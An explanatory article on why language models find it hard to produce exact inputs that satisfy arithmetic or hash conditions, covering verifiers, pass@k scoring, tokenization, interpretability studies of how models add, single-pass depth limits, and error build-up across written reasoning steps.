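# Why language models struggle to find exact inputs that satisfy arithmetic and hash conditions

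## Running a computation and finding an input for it

A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and writes by predicting text piece by piece. Current models explain computer code well and can often work out what a short program will return for a given input, a task called *forward evaluation*. The *exact-input problem* is the reverse task of finding an input for which a given computation returns a required result. Every digit or character of that input has to be right. A model can evaluate a program correctly and explain each line of it, yet still fail to find such an input.

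A small piece of arithmetic contains both tasks:

> Find a whole number x between 0 and 96, greater than 20, such that (x·x + 6) mod 97 = 42.

In modular arithmetic, "a mod 97" is the remainder when a is divided by 97, so it lies between 0 and 96. Numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 97 mod 97 is 0, 98 mod 97 is 1 and 200 mod 97 is 6.

Running the computation forwards with x = 91 gives 91 × 91 = 8281, and adding 6 makes 8287. Since 97 × 85 = 8245, dividing 8287 by 97 leaves a remainder of 42. 91 is also greater than 20, so it solves the problem. The calculation requires no choices or guesses, and it doesn't show how 91 was found.

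*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, calls forward evaluation "output prediction" and the exact-input problem "input prediction". CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 Python functions between 3 and 13 lines long, sets both tasks for every function, according to *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026). In real software, an input may be an object with many fields. The prompts in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) therefore include the object's layout with its values blanked out, so that the model only has to fill in the values.

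### Where such problems arise

Exact-input problems arise wherever a condition is easy to state and someone needs something that meets it. Software testers need inputs that make a program run a particular branch of its code. *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code* (Bouras and Mechtaev, 2026) uses an example from a mathematical library, where a branch runs only if the product of the sine and cosine of x is negative and the absolute value of x is at least 2. One input that works is x = 2.0. Checksums also set exact conditions. An international bank account number includes two check digits, chosen so that the whole number, with its letters converted to digits, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Hash functions, which map any input to a short fixed-length value, pose a much harder version of the same task. Mathematicians look for objects with prescribed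 properties, such as a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. In August 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of unsolved problems with computer-checkable answers, marked this problem as solved by AI after a team of three people and Anthropic's model Claude produced a solution. Puzzles also require exact inputs, from sudoku to programming puzzles that ask for an input that makes a short program return True.

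### Cheap to check, expensive to find

A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a proposed input meets the condition and returns yes or no. A *candidate* is a proposed input that the verifier has not yet checked. In the example, the verifier makes sure that x is in the right range, then squares it, adds 6, divides by 97 and compares the remainder with 42. There are 76 candidates, the numbers from 21 to 96, so someone with no idea how to solve the problem would need at most 76 checks.

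The difference hardly matters with numbers this small, but it would if the modulus had 60 digits instead of two. A computer could still do the multiplication, addition and division for one check in a tiny fraction of a second, but there would be around 10^60 candidates. Each extra digit makes a check slightly slower and multiplies the number of candidates by ten. Similarly, checking a proposed grid for the Hadamard matrix means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, while there are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid.

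Testing every candidate takes work in proportion to their number, but a good method can take far less. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan et al., 2021) gives the example of finding a divisor of a certain 60-digit number, other than 1 and the number itself. Checking a candidate takes a single division, but trying divisors one after another would take far too long. Algorithms from number theory, such as the quadratic sieve, avoid most of that work. To solve an exact-input problem, a model has to know or discover a shortcut like this and carry it out without error, or test a large number of candidates.

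Complexity theory formalizes the difference between checking a solution and finding one. Schuster and colleagues put a time limit on the verifier, which places the question "does this puzzle have a solution?" in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly confirm a yes when given a solution. Their puzzles can express every problem in that class. Whether solutions that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Most computer scientists expect that the answer is no, based on long experience, but there is no general proof.

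### Near misses, and how many answers there are

In the example, x = 36 gives 36² + 6 = 1302, which leaves a remainder of 41, one short of the target. The candidate x = 90 is next to the solution but leaves a remainder of 55. The verifier rejects both, just as it rejects every other wrong candidate. In the notation of *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a verifier's score is either 0 or 1. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), where models set puzzles for one another, an input that crashes the puzzle program or runs past the time limit also counts as incorrect.

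This is a stricter standard than people usually apply to a language model's writing. An explanation of the mod-97 condition can still be mostly good with one wrong digit, and a reader may not notice the error, but changing one digit of a correct input produces a different input that usually fails the condition.

The example is carefully worded to have exactly one solution. Without the requirement that x be greater than 20, a second number would also work. If the required remainder were 11 instead of 42, no number would work. As x ranges from 0 to 96, 48 of the 97 possible remainders occur for two values of x each, one occurs for a single value, and the other 48 never occur.

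Having several solutions is not a problem if the grader runs the check on the submitted input. A grader who compares answers with a key would mark a valid input wrong if it differs from the one in the key. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) reports scores on CRUXEval, which runs the function on the model's input and compares the result with the required output. Henniger and Poesia likewise accept any input that makes a model-written puzzle return True, even if it isn't the intended solution.

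A puzzle with no solution causes more trouble, because we learn nothing about a model from its failure to solve it. One puzzle in the collection by Schuster and colleagues is to find a cycle that would disprove the Collatz conjecture, a claim about what happens when one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n by 3n + 1. Mathematicians believe the conjecture, so the puzzle is probably impossible, and in that case no solver can reach 100% on the collection. When Epoch AI announced its list of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath*, it set a target of at least an 80% chance, as judged by the mathematician who contributed the problem, that a solution exists and is small enough to check. It later withdrew one problem after losing confidence that such a solution exists. It withdrew two more in July 2026 because their verifiers, which are themselves code and can be wrong, would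 not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, short chunks such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through its layers, the successive stages of calculation that make up the network. A *single forward pass* is one run through the layers, with no written intermediate steps. The model then adds the new token to the text and starts again from the first layer.

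A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations that depend on one another's results can fit in one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that the longest chain of dependent operations in one pass of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662. An operation here means something like adding or multiplying two of the network's internal numbers, and a single step of schoolbook arithmetic may take many of these. In the standard design, a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only through the text.

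It therefore helps to have the model write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the idea and illustrated it with a word problem. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the sample question in the prompt had only a bare answer, the model replied that 27 were left. After the researchers added worked steps to the sample, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. In the mod-97 example, a chain of thought for the forward check would contain 8281, 8287 and 8245, and the model could read each number back instead of holding everything inside one pass.

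The model writes these steps by the same next-word prediction as the rest of its text, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, and asking it to show its reasoning can be enough to make it write them. It does not use a calculator, so if it predicts 8271 instead of 8281, the later steps will start from the wrong number. Developers have since gone beyond prompting with "reasoning models", which learn to reason in text by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Henniger and Poesia trace these models from OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 onwards.

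### Counting successes over several attempts

A model's answers vary between attempts, so researchers often let it try a problem more than once. *Pass@k* is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging this chance over all the problems gives the expected pass@k.

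Nobody knows p exactly, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show that putting the measured success rate into the formula gives a biased result. They collect n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. This is the chance that a random choice of k of the recorded attempts includes at least one success. The correction can be large. With 2 successes in 200 attempts and k = 100, it gives 75%, while the naive formula gives 63%.

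A pass@k score is achievable in practice only if there is a way to pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues tested how much the selection method matters on 164 small programming tasks. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the tasks with one attempt. With 100 attempts per task, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the tests that define a correct program to choose an attempt, but 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. In exact-input problems, the condition itself can be used to check each attempt.

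But a high pass@k may have little to do with reasoning. A guesser that picks at random from the 76 candidates in the example has a pass@1 of 1.3%, a pass@10 of 12%, and a pass@100 of 73%. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach a correct answer by luck, and recommends values between 2 and 32. With only 76 candidates, even 32 attempts give a random guesser a substantial chance of success. A pass@k figure is therefore hard to interpret without k and, for exact-input problems, the number of candidates.

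### Three test conditions

What a model may do before it answers matters at least as much as how many attempts it gets. Under the strictest condition, *no written steps*, the model reads the mod-97 problem and must answer 91 immediately. (The answer may take two tokens and so two passes, but no working appears between them.) Under the second, *written steps without tools*, the model can write as much as its limits allow, but it still has to predict every product and remainder itself. Under the third, *access to code execution*, the model can write a short loop that tries the 76 candidates and returns 91 almost instantly. Success under this condition is evidence that the model can translate the problem into code, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the arithmetic itself.

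Results from the three conditions should be reported separately. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a setup of the third kind, in which models get a Python tool, a command line, web search and a budget of a million output tokens, and run four times on each problem. The results therefore reflect what the models and tools can solve together. Some developers report results with and without tools separately. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, does this for Humanity's Last Exam.

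*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compares the first two conditions directly, but only on forward evaluation. It covers 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs, with tools, retrieval and code execution switched off. Among completed responses, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 74.8% right with reasoning set to high and 25.2% with reasoning off. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 63.8% to 8.6%, and the smaller Qwen3.8-27B from 39.4% to 6.3%. All three models scored much higher with written steps, even though they only had to follow a program forwards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's "minimal" reasoning setting, so its 25.2% may include some written working and does not fit cleanly under the first condition.

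## How a model calculates without writing steps down

When a model has to answer without writing steps down, it does the whole calculation in the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Interpretability researchers, who study what those numbers represent, know more about how models add than about how they do other arithmetic. A model with a few billion parameters can get nearly all two-digit sums right by combining several partial clues about the result. The same clues narrow down a product much less, and they barely narrow down a remainder.

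### How numbers become tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, determines how much of a number the model has to produce in one pass. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 use a separate token for every digit, while Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 have single tokens for multi-digit numbers. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) illustrates the difference with 347 + 231 = 578. A model with one token per digit writes 5, 7 and 8 in three successive passes, but a model with a token for 578 has to produce all three digits in one pass.

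Random guessing would succeed once in a thousand times with either format, but the two kinds of model learn differently because training corrects each token separately. If a digit-by-digit model writes 579 and only the last digit is wrong, the correction applies to that digit alone, whereas a whole-number model's correction doesn't identify the wrong digit. Baeumel and colleagues trained small four-layer models on three-digit addition, with the units digit first. The digit-by-digit models learned the task quickly from every random starting point, and the whole-number models did not. The researchers also trained models that read one format and wrote the other, and concluded that the output format makes the difference. However, the best whole-number models got 85.3% of sums right, while models that read separate digits and wrote whole numbers got 98.9%, so the input format seems to matter too.

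Writing the units digit first avoids a difficulty in ordinary notation. In 38 + 47 = 85, a digit-by-digit model has to write the 8 first, and that digit depends on whether 8 + 7 reaches 10. The model therefore has to partly compute the second digit before it writes the first. Baeumel and colleagues looked for this early computation with *probes*, small classifiers that learn to read a value from a model's internal state. In units-first order, probes could read little beyond the next digit. In ordinary order, they read the second digit correctly 29% of the time in one digit-writing model and 69% in another, where chance is about 10%.

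Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers too long for a single token into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 8281 becomes 828 and 1, while 18281 becomes 182 and 81. The tens digit is at the end of the first token in 8281 but at the start of the second in 18281. To line up the digits of two numbers, the model therefore also has to account for the length of each. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which grouping from the left lowered arithmetic accuracy, and grouping from the right or splitting into single digits raised it.

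Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 reported how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models across the two formats without noting it. Some published differences in arithmetic ability may partly come from differences in what each model has to produce per pass.

### Adding two numbers in one pass

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel pathways, as Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) recount in *Modular Arithmetic*. One pathway estimates the size of the result, and the other computes its last digit exactly.

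In 38 + 47, the last digits 8 and 7 give a sum ending in 5, which a model can store as one entry in a small addition table. Meanwhile, a number a little under 40 plus a number a little under 50 gives something in the eighties. The only number in the eighties that ends in 5 is 85. A schoolchild would carry a 1 from the units to the tens, but this procedure doesn't need to because the rough estimate already includes it. The estimate only has to be good enough to rule out 75 and 95.

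A network has to represent "ends in 5" and "about 85" as numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models do this, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three represent a number partly by a quantity that grows steadily with it and partly by positions on circles, which together form a kind of helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number a is at an angle of 360° × a/T, so numbers that differ by T share a position.

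Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as when one turns the hand of a clock. For 38 + 47 the angles work out as follows:

| Period | Angle of 38 | Angle of 47 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 360°, the same as 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 540°, the same as 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 136.8° | 169.2° | 306° | 85 |

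The circle with period 100 would be enough by itself if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error turns 85 into 84 or 87. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit much easier to read exactly.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the process from start to finish:

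1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at its own place in the text.
2. Mostly in layers 9 to 14, it copies both to the last position, where the answer will begin.
3. In layers 14 to 18, it combines them into a helix for the sum.
4. In layers 19 to 27, it converts that helix into a preference for one answer token.

To check whether the model uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a different sum and then replaced its internal state for one number with the helix of the original number. At best this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 points, against 8.34 when they inserted the complete original state. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 combine the two helices using the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix of the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, than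 in the other two.

An earlier paper, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), emphasised individual neurons, the single units within a layer. It described a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each favour some answers over others. In the paper's example, 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a small number. No single neuron identifies 158, but their combined effect makes it the most likely answer.

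Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could keep most of its arithmetic ability with about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total. They could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule they could name. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. On the problems the model got wrong, enough rules applied, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. These errors therefore came from a small shortfall in combined support rather than from an identifiable step that failed.

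In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues found more order in the same kind of model, identifying separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. They tested these groups by transplanting activity from one sum to another. While Llama 3 8B worked on 347 + 231 = 578, they gave its units group the activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, with the new units digit and the old tens and hundreds. Such transplants changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24%, 15% and 33.5%, so these groups account for at most part of the calculation.

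Many of the simple rules from 2024 fit into this arrangement. A neuron that responds to even results sits in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 sits in the hundreds group. How the model handles carries remains unexplained. When a transplanted units digit should have added 1 to the tens, the model mostly left the tens unchanged, which suggests that it handles carries elsewhere. The main experiments used only sums without carries, and the researchers did not study multiplication or division.

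### Why products and remainders fit poorly

In a sum of two numbers, each digit of the result depends on two digits and a carry of at most 1. In a product, a digit can depend on many more. The tens digit of 91 × 91 = 8281 depends on two small products, 9 × 1 and 1 × 9. In a product of two six-digit numbers, one of the middle digits depends on six such products, plus a carry that may have two digits. Separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds therefore cannot compute the digits of a product independently of one another.

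A rough size and a last digit don't determine the answer either. An estimate within 1% of 8281 could be anywhere from 8199 to 8363, and 17 numbers in that range end in 1. The model would have to get the two middle digits some other way.

Remainders are harder because the model needs the exact number to calculate them. The example condition requires the model to reduce 8287 modulo 97. Knowing the last digit doesn't narrow down the result, because numbers that end in 7 can leave any of the 97 possible remainders. An estimate accurate to within 1% covers 165 numbers, which also include every possible remainder. Combining the two clues still leaves 17 candidates, each with a different remainder.

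A circle with period 97 would solve this problem, because the position of 8287 on it is the remainder. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that small networks trained only on modular addition develop circular representations. The circles they found in general-purpose models suit decimal notation, and a model would need a new one for each modulus a problem might contain. Their only test of modular arithmetic was whether a number is odd or even, which the circle with period 2 shows directly. For multiplication by 1.5 and whole-number division by 5, the helix captured less of what the model uses than a generic statistical summary did, so models probably represent something beyond the helix for those tasks.

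Test results show the same split. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with little or no written reasoning did very well at addition and averages, but none scored above 60% on multiplication, division or powers, using a measure based on relative error. Models that could reason at length did much better, but they wrote 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation.

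### What a fixed number of layers allows

Theorists describe the limit on a single pass with circuits, networks of simple gates that each compute one yes-or-no value. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of gate layers, however long the input. The number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length, and some gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. *Let Me Think!* (2025) draws on a proof that circuits of this kind can closely approximate any transformer (the standard design for language models) that has a fixed number of layers. Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, a single pass therefore cannot decide in general whether a route connects two points in a network.

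Making the layers wider is a poor substitute for adding more of them. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a model of fixed depth could go beyond TC⁰ only if its width grew drastically with the length of the input. A chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length doesn't help either.

None of this rules out the arithmetic in the mod-97 example. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰. Multiplication and division with remainder are too, so a single pass could in principle do all three. Another theorem, by Chen, Peng and Wu, guarantees that a transformer will fail at a long enough series of dependent operations. But in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculates that for the 28-layer model Qwen-2.5-7B, the guarantee begins only when the number of tokens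 in the prompt has more than 10^34 digits. The theorems describe how difficulty grows with the input, so they don't explain failures on short problems, which show what models have learned to do within their layers.

Those failures are large. Kurtulush compared direct answers with written steps in three models from 2024 that have no separate reasoning phase. Direct answers had a limit of 32 tokens on most tests, which leaves little room for working but isn't strictly a single pass. On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems that take two to eight steps, the results were:

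| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 39.9% | 93.8% |

On two multiple-choice tests that mostly require knowledge, writing out steps raised accuracy by 0 to 4.6 percentage points. Within the benchmarks, direct answers became less accurate as problems required more dependent steps, while accuracy with written steps stayed roughly level.

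*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports the same limit in larger models. Without writing steps down, the frontier models of 2025 could not do more than a few additions in a row when they also had to look up each number to add. They also failed to multiply even two matrices, which are grids of numbers whose product requires many small multiplications and additions.

When each result determines the next input, one early error can make every later result wrong. Suppose a model has to apply the rule from the mod-97 example four times, starting with 91. The correct values are 42, 24, 0 and 6. If the model gets 41 instead of 42 and makes no further mistake, it continues with 38, 92 and 31. An error of 1 in a running total would still be an error of 1 at the end, but here it produces later values with no obvious relation to the correct ones. Hash functions are designed to scatter their results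 in this way. The only wrong first value that would still lead to the correct later values is 55, because 55 and 42 add up to 97 and their squares leave the same remainder.

Even looking up two facts in succession is hard for a model in one pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on birth years. When the prompt named a person whose birth year the model had learned, every model answered correctly at least 99.1% of the time. When the model had to find the year through a second person, most did little better than chance. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Putting 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of that advantage.

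Some developers try to replace written steps with *latent* steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back into itself without producing words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined one such model, CODI, on chains of arithmetic modulo 50. With two or three operations, the intermediate results appeared in the latent steps. With four or more, in chains of up to 31 operations, the researchers found only some of the intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) contains a proof that no training method can compress the reasoning for truly serial tasks into a few latent steps or tokens. Adding meaningless filler tokens doesn't help either.

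### Intermediate values that the model never writes

A model that answers directly might still compute intermediate results. In the problem a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, for example, the answer is 6 and the sub-answer is 5. Kudo and colleagues concluded in 2026 that models derive sub-answers only while writing the chain of thought. Their probes could recover the sub-answer about half the time before the chain began and 95% to 100% of the time within it.

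Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that probes are weak evidence either way. In one test, sets of prompts differed in a single digit, so any difference at the end of the prompt had to come from that digit. A probe that compared the prompts within a set could read the digit there about 80% to 95% of the time. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12% to 27% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance. A probe can therefore miss a value that is present. A successful probe can also mislead, because even an irrelevant colour word left a trace at the end of the prompt. A probe that seems to read the sub-answer 5 may be reading the 3 and the 2 instead.

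A better test is to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes. Shalev Merin did this with Qwen2.5-7B, which gets 69% of such problems right without writing out steps. Suppose the model is working on a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, and the partner problem is a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 2. Both answers are 6, but b is 5 in the first problem and 4 in the second. If the model carries the value of b forward from the equation for b, replacing its state at the later positions with the partner's should change its answer to 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem.

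That happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, although the experiment replaced the state at all five positions between the equation and the start of the answer, in every layer. Replacing the state at the digit that differed between the two problems produced the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs. The model apparently goes back to the original digits just before answering. Those digits matter until layer 23 of 28, so the model forms the answer in its late layers. These results would also fit a memorised table of answers for every combination of three digits, in which case there might be no separate sub-answer.

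In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer about 8% of the time, mostly through the equals sign just before the answer, so there may still be a weak early trace of the final answer. These results support Kudo and colleagues' finding about the sub-answer, but only for single-digit problems that one model answered correctly, while they studied nine models. When the model wrote a chain, the method could not determine whether it had the sub-answer beforehand.

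The same model does use unwritten intermediate values in other tasks. Shalev Merin asked it for the capital of the country containing a given city, which required identifying the country without naming it. When the part of the internal state that represents the country was replaced with that of another country, the model answered with the other country's capital in 79% of pairs. Recalling a fact about a familiar city evidently produces an intermediate result that the model can use, whereas the small sums did not.

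Looped models can also fit more steps in before an answer, because they run the same layers several times for each token. Without writing steps down, the looped model Ouro-1.4B solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems after one loop and 23% after four. Nearly all of the gain came with the second loop, which also improved results on tests without arithmetic. In problems of the form a + b − c, Shalev Merin found a faint trace of the unwritten sum a + b just before the last digit of the answer. Replacing the trace changed that digit in 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random replacement. The trace may not be an intermediate result, since adding c back to the finished answer also gives a + b.

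## How errors build up over many written steps

With a chain of thought, a model can do far more operations in a row than it can in a single pass. If it is applying the mod-97 rule repeatedly and has written 42, it can read that number back and continue for a thousand more values, with about the same amount of work for each. But over a long calculation, the model also has many chances to write a wrong number.

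### What the written values add

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 to multiply two numbers and answer with only the integer. The model got every product right when both numbers were at most 126, but it answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. With written steps, this problem splits into 127 × 80 = 10,160, 127 × 2 = 254 and one addition. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, GPT-5 got 14.2% of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 20.6% to 42.2%.

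In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. Each copy listed its operations ("subtract 10 from both sides"), but the copies differed in how often they also wrote down the resulting equation. Copies that wrote the equation more often were more accurate. The copy that never wrote it did no better than a model trained to answer without any reasoning, so listing the operations helped little unless the model also recorded their results.

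Relying on recorded results can also cause errors. Nadgir and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver can undo. When they did this with a probability of 0.2 per operation, the copy that always wrote the equation got 333 answers right, against 473 for the copy that never did. At a probability of 0.3, the counts were 190 and 428. A copy that relies on the written equation tends to carry any mistake in it into later steps.

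### The simplest error model

Suppose a calculation has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets all n steps right is then qⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 37% chance of getting all 100 steps of a calculation right (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it has about a 61% chance of getting all 500 steps right (0.999⁵⁰⁰).

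By the same formula, the chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* draws the optimistic conclusion that improvements that hardly show on a short test can greatly extend the calculations a model can finish. In 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun had used the same formula to argue, more pessimistically, that models which write one token after another are bound to fail on long outputs.

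Both arguments assume that the success rate is the same at every step and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Their results also depend on what counts as a step. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to counting every token. Using other researchers' measurements, they estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest get easier to predict as the text grows. If 9 tokens in a 100-token text each carried a 1% risk of error and the others carried none, the chance of a correct text would be 91%, compared with 37% if all 100 carried that risk.

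This is a good objection to applying the formula to an essay, but it is weaker for a line such as 8281 + 6 = 8287, where most of the tokens are digits that a later step will use. Arbuzov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their own formula together on one benchmark. For exact calculation, counting operations makes more sense than counting tokens, which leaves the question of whether errors in those operations are independent.

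### Errors that depend on earlier steps

Some arithmetic errors seem to occur independently and at a constant rate. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google asked models to add two random numbers of up to 100 digits and to write just the answer. Many of the errors occurred in borderline columns, where the model carried a 1 when the digits added up to 9 or failed to carry when they added up to 10. The researchers selected problems with exactly 15 borderline columns, which typically had about 75 digits, and counted how many of these columns each model got right before its first such error. The counts were often close to what would be expected if every borderline column had the same, independent chance of error, especially for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

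The other common error was to shift one of the numbers by a few places before adding. One such error can make nearly the whole answer wrong, and these errors don't follow the formula. GPT-5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so one more digit could make a problem easier.

Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* had models keep a running total over many turns of a conversation and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. A turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its existing total, so errors carried over from earlier turns were not counted again. Models without a reasoning phase still did worse at turn 100 when the record contained more wrong totals, and larger models were no more resistant. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were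 unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

Reasoning models still have this problem on some tasks. *R-Horizon* (2025) reports that on chains of separate problems, their accuracy falls further below the theoretical value as the chain grows. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar decline on puzzles that require rearranging items into a given order. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If its error rate per move were constant, it would have solved 47% at 30 moves and 29% at 50, given its 78% at 10.

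Guo and colleagues therefore assume that the error rate grows with each step. With the values they use for GPT-4o, it starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, so the chance of success falls to one half after 22 moves, instead of 34 at a constant 2%. They attribute the rising error rate to the model's attention to earlier states weakening as the text grows, but the part of this effect they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase. The puzzles also require the model to find the moves, so some failures may come from poor search rather than accumulated errors.

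In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) tested models on arithmetic that required no search. They gave 15 open models two numbers and a complete list of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions to carry out. Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5 steps to 20% for 95. This time the decline was much slower than the formula predicts, since a constant error rate that gives 63% at 5 steps would give about 0.02% at 95. The curve flattens because the models differ widely in accuracy, and once the weaker ones have failed, the remaining score comes from the stronger ones.

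The written steps themselves fit the formula more closely. Among models that showed their steps, the share of steps completed before the first error fell from 89% to 28% as the procedures got longer. A constant success rate of about 96% per step would give 89% at 5 steps and 26% at 95. The measured shares are also averages over different models, so the match may be partly luck. Steps also varied in difficulty. Accuracy dropped by almost 24 percentage points when a step could refer to values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. Many failures involved skipped steps or a missing answer, which a formula for arithmetic errors doesn't cover.

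### What checking changes

The formula also leaves out correction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure in which a model produces a step, checks it, keeps the first result that passes and tries again if none has passed yet, up to R times. If a check rejects an attempt with a probability of at most ρ, and an accepted result is wrong with a probability of at most α, the chance that all N steps end up correct is at least

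[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

In one hypothetical example, a calculation has 100 steps, with up to 12 attempts at each. A check rejects half of all attempts, and at most 1 in 5,000 of the results it accepts is wrong. The calculation then succeeds at least 95.6% of the time and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average. If all the rejected attempts were wrong, a model that never checked its steps would complete the calculation correctly less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

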